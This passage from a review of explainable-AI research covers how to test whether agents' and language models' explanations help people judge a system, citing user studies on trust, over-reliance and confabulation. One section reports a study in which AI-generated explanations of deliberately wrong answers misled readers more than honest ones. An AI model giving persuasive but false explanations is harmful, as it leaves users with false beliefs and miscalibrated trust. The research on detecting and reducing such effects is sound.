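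A high alpha shows that the statements belong together but not what they measure. One of the three groups in the short version consists of all five negative statements, and people may have answered these alike because of their negative wording rather than a shared subject. With the short version, the reported significant difference was between counterfactual explanations and probability scores, and the advantage over no explanation did not appear. Silva and colleagues say that the short version still needs validation in a separate study, and builders would do better to wait for that before relying on its three subscores.

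### Explainability, trust and accuracy

People who gave higher explainability scores also tended to trust the agent more (a correlation of 0.56) and to find it more socially competent (0.43). The correlation with the number of questions they answered correctly was only 0.15. Based on the squared correlations, explainability scores account for about 31 percent of the variation in trust and about 2 percent of the variation in the number of correct answers.

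Silva and colleagues say in their discussion that explainability improves performance, but a correlation across people can't establish that. People who are doing well may find the explanations clearer. Another possible cause of the trust result is that generous people give high marks on any questionnaire. If better explanations had produced the trust, conditions with higher explainability scores should also have had clearly higher trust, but none of the eight conditions differed significantly from any other in trust or accuracy.

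So a high explainability score is a poor substitute for measuring whether people make better decisions, which requires a different kind of experiment.

### Length and detail

The people who ranked the robots in 2017 disagreed about how much an explanation should include, and later research hasn't settled this. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, describes a study of 100 people in which longer explanations with more new concepts slowed readers down and left them less satisfied. It also reports that explanations with a moderate amount of detail increased trust when a system had violated people's expectations.

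One way to shorten an explanation without making it vague is to answer a narrower question. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, does this for agents that choose actions by working through a tree of goals, conditions and preferences. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) In an example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card to get into the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

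- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, whose office has better coffee, was out.
- It prefers its own card to a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop.

If the user instead asks, "Why did you get your own card and not a colleague's?", the algorithm removes everything that applies equally to both options. The agent could get kitchen coffee with either card, so Ann and the shop are irrelevant. The two remaining parts are that the agent had its own card and that it prefers to use it.

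Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers, and some that these answers produced more trust and perceived understanding. However, giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. The method takes its reasons from the tree that the agent uses to choose, so an explanation can be faithful and still be poorly received.

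Other results weakly favour more detail. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three designs for a robot that explains how it avoids obstacles. The design with richer and more practical information received the highest ratings. The table shows four of the differences, with the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, before and after correction for multiple comparisons.

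| Statement | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is complete | 0.016 | 0.046 |
| It has sufficient detail | 0.019 | 0.058 |
| The robot provides appropriate information | 0.031 | 0.091 |
| The robot is dependable | 0.047 | 0.134 |

All four differences are statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 before the correction, but only the difference in completeness remains significant after it. That result is also the least surprising, since a more detailed explanation is almost by definition more complete. The results on dependability, which would matter more to a user, could easily be due to chance.

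The best amount of detail may depend on what the builder wants from the reader. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) tested software that reviews programmers' code, keeping the quality of the recommendations constant and varying only the explanation. The paper hypothesizes that trust keeps rising with detail, while agreement with the recommendation peaks at a moderate level because a longer explanation gives a developer more to dispute. This remains a hypothesis because the two versions with explanations did not differ significantly after correction. If it is right, a builder who shortens explanations to maximize agreement may be removing the details that let people find mistakes.

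### Who reads it and who seems to have written it

Average ratings also hide differences between readers. Ehsan and Riedl noticed in the written comments on the *Frogger* rationales that people with technical backgrounds differed from others in how well they understood the rationales and how much confidence the rationales gave them. *The Who in XAI* followed this up with the three robots, this time using moves from a fully trained Q-learning agent and having the numerical robot display the numbers that determined its actions. One group with a background in AI and one without compared the robots on confidence, intelligence, understandability, friendliness and whether they deserved a second chance.

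Ehsan and colleagues found that both groups trusted the numbers too much, and that people with an AI background were more prone to this, despite having the training to know the limits of such numbers. Testing an explainer on the engineers who built it is therefore a poor way to find out how it will affect passengers, and it may not even show how well the engineers understand it.

Readers with the same background can still rate explanations differently. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) personalized the order in which an explanation of a recommendation presents its points. When the order matched the individual user, 63.1 percent gave the highest rating for comprehension, compared with 32.8 to 44.3 percent for the three other orders. For naturalness, 54.9 percent gave the top rating, compared with 27.9 to 37.7 percent. People were no more likely to accept the recommendations. This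 improvement is attractive to builders because reordering an explanation need not change its claims.

People's reactions to an explanation also depend on whether they think a human or an AI system produced it. In *The Explanation That Hits Home*, Ferguson, Aoyagui and colleagues (2024) studied explanations of why a remark might be subtly sexist, a subject on which reasonable people disagree. Their 20 participants judged written and spoken explanations by humans and AI systems. Four groups of characteristics shaped their reactions: tone, grammatical elements, the sophistication of the argument and the explanation's relation to the user. The effect of these characteristics varied with who participants thought the author was.

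Participants also used the characteristics to guess the author, which makes the effects hard to separate. A warmer tone could change how people react to the argument directly, or by convincing them that a human wrote it. Because it had only 20 participants and such a sensitive subject, *The Explanation That Hits Home* is more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting how passengers will react to a car. Its results are still a reason for caution in applying findings about human explanations to AI, because the same words may come across differently from a machine.

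### Designing a rating study

The main weakness of the *Frogger* and Silva studies is that their ratings could not depend on whether an explanation was true of an agent. A builder can fix this by using agents whose reasons are known. The search-and-rescue engineers are suitable because Search, which explores first, and Rescue, which clears rubble as it goes, may both move east from the same room for different reasons.

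The builder writes two explanations of that move, one about exploring and one about clearing rubble, and pairs each explanation with each agent. Every participant sees one of the four combinations. The ratings below are invented.

| Agent | "I am exploring a new room" | "I am going to clear rubble" |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 3.6 (true) | 4.1 (false) |
| Rescue | 3.2 (false) | 4.3 (true) |

The effect of truth is the average rating of the true explanations minus the average of the false ones:

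D = (3.6 + 4.3)/2 − (4.1 + 3.2)/2 = 3.95 − 3.65 = 0.30.

The effect of the wording is the average rating for rubble minus the average for exploring, or 4.2 − 3.4 = 0.8. In this example, which reason people read affects their ratings more than whether it is true. A study that included only the Search agent would have led researchers to recommend the false explanation.

After a single ambiguous move, participants can't tell a true explanation from a false one, so D should be close to zero. The builder should therefore ask participants again after they have watched the agent make ten more moves. If D grows, people are checking the explanation against what they see. If it stays near zero while ratings remain high, the ratings measure only plausibility, and the builder also needs one of the tests of faithfulness.

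The explanations should differ in only one respect at a time. To test whether people value a reason, the study should compare an explanation that gives one with a comment of the same length and tone that gives no real reason. To test whether they value the wider view, it should use comments of equal length. The explanations should come from the actual software and include bad ones, because users will receive those too.

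The ratings of the exemplary rationales suggest that participants compare explanations when they see them side by side. This helps in choosing between two designs but doesn't show how good either one is. Users normally see one explanation at a time, so a study of absolute quality should present explanations individually. It should also tell all participants the same thing about who wrote the explanations, or ask them afterwards who they thought wrote them.

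Researchers need to choose the moves as carefully as the participants. The 2019 study had 128 participants but only five moves, so a lucky comment on one move could affect a fifth of the ratings, however many people took part. A better study would draw dozens of moves at random, include failures, and give each participant a different selection in a different order. Silva and colleagues kept the order fixed so that every group had the same experience, but this meant everyone rated the explanations after the same run of mistakes.

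Builders can use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale as their questionnaire. It has eight statements on matters such as whether an explanation has sufficient detail, and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used it with a five-point scale. Silva and colleagues object that experts in explainable AI shaped the scale and that it was not intended for untrained users. Any questionnaire should have equal numbers of positive and negative statements and make sense to people who received no explanation. A trial run is worthwhile, if only to catch technical errors. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* lost one of the 11 statements on its trust scale because of such an error.

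The statements should also separate understanding from persuasion. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared two ways of explaining why software had flagged a review as fake. One of its statements was that the explanation "made me believe the AI made the right decision". When the system is wrong, agreement with that statement is a bad result. A builder who includes it should report the answers separately for right and wrong decisions.

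Written comments reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, but someone has to read them. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) asked 128 people whether explanations written by a language model had changed their understanding of an AI system or their trust in it. A keyword search found scepticism or no change in 7 answers. When the researchers coded the answers by meaning, they classed 21 as reduced trust, scepticism or no change in trust, and 80 as gains. The question may have encouraged favourable answers because it suggested that a change was expected.

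Before collecting any data, the builder should choose one main comparison and the smallest difference that would matter. By the formula above, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 174 people per group. All other comparisons are secondary and need correction for multiple tests. With 20 independent statements and no real differences, the chance that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

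A single session may not be enough either. Ehsan and colleagues point out that all their conclusions come from one-time encounters, in which novelty could have raised the ratings. Their first 2019 study lasted 49 minutes on average, and someone who enjoys a robot's explanations for that long may want to turn them off after a month. Asking the same people again after several weeks of use would show whether the preference lasts.

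## Testing whether explanations help people judge the system

A passenger who likes a car's explanations may still not notice when the car is about to make a mistake. Passengers' ratings of the explanations don't measure this, so researchers give people a task with a right answer and compare how well they do with and without the explanations.

### Three tasks with a right answer

With the search-and-rescue engineer, the most common tasks would be:

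- *Finding the cause of a failure.* The engineer stops outside a room and does nothing. The participant has to work out what in the building caused this.
- *Predicting the next action.* The participant watches the engineer move east, reads the explanation and says where it will go next.
- *Accepting or rejecting advice.* The engineer recommends a route, which is sometimes a bad one, and the participant decides whether to follow it.

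The last task needs two measurements. Let C be the share of correct advice that people accept and W the share of wrong advice that they accept. A high W is over-reliance, while a low C means that people are ignoring good advice. If the system is right with probability q, the share of good decisions is

A = qC + (1 − q)(1 − W).

In a hypothetical study, an explanation raises the rate at which people accept correct advice (C) from 70 to 80 percent and the rate at which they accept wrong advice (W) from 50 to 60 percent. If the system is right half the time, the share of advice that people judge correctly (A) stays at 60 percent. If it is right 90 percent of the time, A rises from 68 to 76 percent. Researchers who reported only A could find the same explanation useless or helpful, depending on how often they made the system fail. C − W stays at 20 points, which shows that people got no better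 at telling good advice from bad.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Zhang and colleagues have tested their decision-path explanations on people twice. In the 2023 study, 40 people made 1,106 comparisons. Each time, they saw the building before and after a move, read two explanations of the move, and chose the more helpful one or called them equal. They preferred the path explanations to the templates and to explanations that GPT-4 wrote from samples of the agent's behaviour. They did not prefer explanations by a human expert who knew the agent's strategy to the path explanations.

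Half of the explanations written from sampled behaviour contained a confabulation, but this made no measurable difference to people's choices. Zhang and colleagues say people may not notice the false details, or may not find an explanation less helpful because of them. The difference matters to builders because highlighting doubtful statements could help only if people are missing the errors.

For the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues asked 29 people, mostly students, to mark anything false or illogical in the explanations. The marks had no significant relationship to the actual confabulations, and they conclude that people can't reliably detect them. The data are too imprecise to support that conclusion. The odds of a mark were 1.6 times as high when an explanation contained a confabulation, but the standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10, so the participants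 could have been good or bad at spotting errors. Interviews gave some support to the view that people can spot them. Some participants recognized that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been right for a different agent.

People also no longer significantly preferred the path explanations to those from sampled behaviour, though they still preferred them to the templates. They clearly preferred the expert's explanations, so the results no longer supported the 2023 finding that GPT-4 could match an expert.

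In the later study, participants also predicted the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. After a path explanation, the odds of a correct guess were 4 to 18 times as high as with a template, an explanation from sampled behaviour or no explanation. The paper's main text and appendix differ on which ratio belongs to which comparison, but all three are significant. These ratios compare odds rather than accuracy, so if 40 percent of guesses were right without an explanation, a ratio of 4 would raise that to 73 percent.

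People found the explanations from sampled behaviour about as helpful as the path explanations, but they predicted far worse after reading the sampled-behaviour ones. A builder who ran only the preference test would have seen no reason to train the tree.

### Finding out why an agent failed

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could diagnose an agent's failure. The agents made coffee in a version of the survival game Crafter. The recipes called for odd ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not rely on common sense.

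Each agent had a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). Singh and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the current state from the next state and the action, Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ). Suppose a user expected the agent to fetch milk. The world model predicts the state that would have followed, and the reverse model uses that prediction to estimate what the world should have looked like for the agent to choose that action. The explanation is a picture of that expected world, though software could also describe in words how it differs from the actual one.

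The researchers trained the agents on fixed layouts, then moved, blocked or removed one object so that the agents failed or worked inefficiently. All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of each attempt, and 37 also saw what the agent had expected at each snapshot. Participants tried to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

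| Change to the layout | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

People with the explanations took no longer and reported less mental effort. These are large differences on a task with a known answer, so they are better evidence than any rating. However, the task suited the method unusually well. Participants had to say what had changed, and the pictures came from a model that had learned only the original layout, so comparing them with the changed kitchen was close to a spot-the-difference puzzle. A plain picture of the original kitchen might have helped as much, but the study did not include one.

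The explanations also raised trust (p ≈ 0.03), even though the agent had gone wrong in all four scenarios. Singh and colleagues count this as a success. That is right if people came to trust the error reports, which were useful, but not if they came to trust the agent.

### When explanations make no difference

Winikoff compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation, using descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.50 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, and 3.0 to 3.2 with full ones. People given no explanation were in between, at 3.33 and 3.50, and did not differ significantly from either group. In two of the six scenarios, people given no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly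 than people given a full one.

People's preferences did not follow their trust. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two, with no significant preference in the others. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it, and so didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip. This would have answered the wrong question for someone who had never thought of tossing it. Contrastive explanations improved people's sense of understanding in only one scenario (p = 0.04), and six tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time.

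Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so more trust was a good outcome, but the study can't show whether contrastive explanations would have raised trust in a faulty robot just as much. Of the 131 people who passed the attention checks, Winikoff also excluded 27 because their answers to two sets of questions about trust disagreed. This is a risky way to select participants when trust is a main outcome.

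Explanations also failed to improve judgement in two user studies of a predictive policing tool, reported in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), whose title quotes a participant. No type of explanation changed any measure of whether people's trust was appropriate. One type raised stated trust in the first study but not in the second. Participants in the first study used the tool to confirm their own professional judgement, so the explanations had little chance to affect it.

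*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations did not raise stated trust. They lowered it for the most accurate classifier and made no difference for one that was almost always wrong, which people distrusted regardless of the explanation. Explanations can mislead people more when the system's wrong answers are hard to recognize, since people easily distrust answers they can see are wrong.

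### Explanations that persuade without informing

Psychologists call an explanation *placebic* if it has the form of a reason but contains no information, such as "The car is slowing down because it needs to reduce its speed." In an early test with software, Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that placebic explanations could produce about as much trust as real ones. Later results vary. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one study in which placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and another in which they raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. It also reports that people did better on tests about chess puzzles after reading explanations they could act on than after placebic ones. Testing what people have learned can therefore reveal empty explanations that a trust questionnaire might miss.

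The length of an explanation can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read a language model's answer and explanation, then estimate the probability that the answer was correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations increased their confidence in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

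Explanations can also lead people to believe false things. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements before and after feedback from an AI system. Some received only a label, true or false, and others also received an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong. Wrong labels changed people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation, and explanations of wrong labels were more persuasive than explanations of right ones. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people from being misled.

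The comparison with honest explanations deserves some caution because one of the paper's examples of a "deceptive" explanation, that an aircraft's black box is bright orange, is true. If the materials contained other mistakes like this, some "deceptive" explanations may have persuaded people because they were correct. The comparison with bare labels has the same weakness, since a true explanation would also make a supposedly wrong label more convincing.

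### Right and wrong answers from language models

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that people could follow but probably not solve. High-school graduates judged whether the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had correctly answered questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one type of explanation, which was the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

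| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | – |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |

Every kind of explanation widened the difference, and traces widened it as much as two-sided arguments did. These figures do not support the abstract's claim that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers than with no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 7-point reduction with two-sided arguments could easily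 be due to chance.

The last column shows how often people said the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument ranked highest, even though it came from a model that had taken no part in answering the question. The trace, which was the only text the answering model wrote before giving its answer, ranked lowest. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time, but only 55.8 percent of their judgements were right.

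A larger experiment found clearer evidence of over-reliance. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, along with prepared answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The last two columns show A, calculated by applying its formula to these results. The 90 percent column is based on the assumption that people would behave the same way with a more accurate system.

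| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct if Theta is right 50% of the time | Correct if Theta is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. They also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was right, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 71 to 28 percent. Explanations can therefore discourage questions that might expose a mistake.

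### Showing uncertainty

One remedy is to make an explanation sound only as confident as the model is. Steyvers and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer, and compared explanations that began by expressing low, medium or high certainty. When the wording matched the model's confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and could better tell which answers were likely to be right.

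This works only to the extent that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and it is less clear what would count as confidence for an agent. An explainer with access to the *Frogger* agent's table could report that the agent rated going right only slightly higher than going up. But both moves might be safe, so a small difference doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's choice is likely to be a mistake. A builder would have to check how often the agent fails at each level of apparent confidence before including that confidence in explanations.

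Other ways of showing uncertainty have a mixed record. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), a simple disclaimer that stays on the screen can be effective. Marking individual uncertain words, or withholding the direct answer, reduces over-reliance but often slows people down and does not reliably improve their decisions overall. A warning that makes people doubt everything lowers W but also C.

### Presenting the case against

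In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments, which they still found fairly helpful. These arguments are promising where a wrong answer could do serious harm, but the evidence comes from one small study. People also accepted fewer right answers with two-sided arguments than with traces. If the model had been right 90 percent of the time and people had behaved the same way, 72 percent of judgements would have been correct with traces and 66 percent with two-sided arguments.

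A driving model could give a reason against its plan, for example that the lane it is moving into ends soon. Winikoff's contrastive explanations don't do this, because they still support the choice. The drawback would also have to be real, because passengers will learn to ignore drawbacks if a language model invents one for every plan.

### Exposing contradictions

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, Theta wrongly stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People agreed with 69.7 percent of those answers, compared with 83.3 percent when the explanation was consistent.

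The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so other features of those three questions may have contributed to the difference. Even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, most people still accepted the answer. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. For an agent, software could also compare the explanation with the planned action, as in the consistency checks for driving models. Neither check would catch an explanation that is consistent and wrong, and people accepted consistent explanations of wrong answers most often.

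### Giving people something to check

Sources were the only addition that made people agree more with Theta's right answers and less with its wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. By the formula for A, sources alone lead to more correct decisions if Theta is right less than about 57 percent of the time, and sources with an explanation do better above that. Even above that threshold, a builder may still prefer sources alone if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

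Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate. Irrelevant or invented sources could make over-reliance worse, since several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. *Trust Me on This* (2026), which tested answers built on retrieved documents, likewise reports that people's trust did not always match the quality of the answer.

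Checking takes time. People spent about half a minute longer on Theta's wrong answers when the answers came with sources alone than when they came with nothing. A loan officer can spare that time, but a passenger in a moving car needs an explanation that names something they can check at a glance, such as "Stopping behind the white van". Seeing the van still doesn't confirm that it is the reason the car is stopping, and only software can check that. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that builders should prevent confabulations instead of leaving users to find them.
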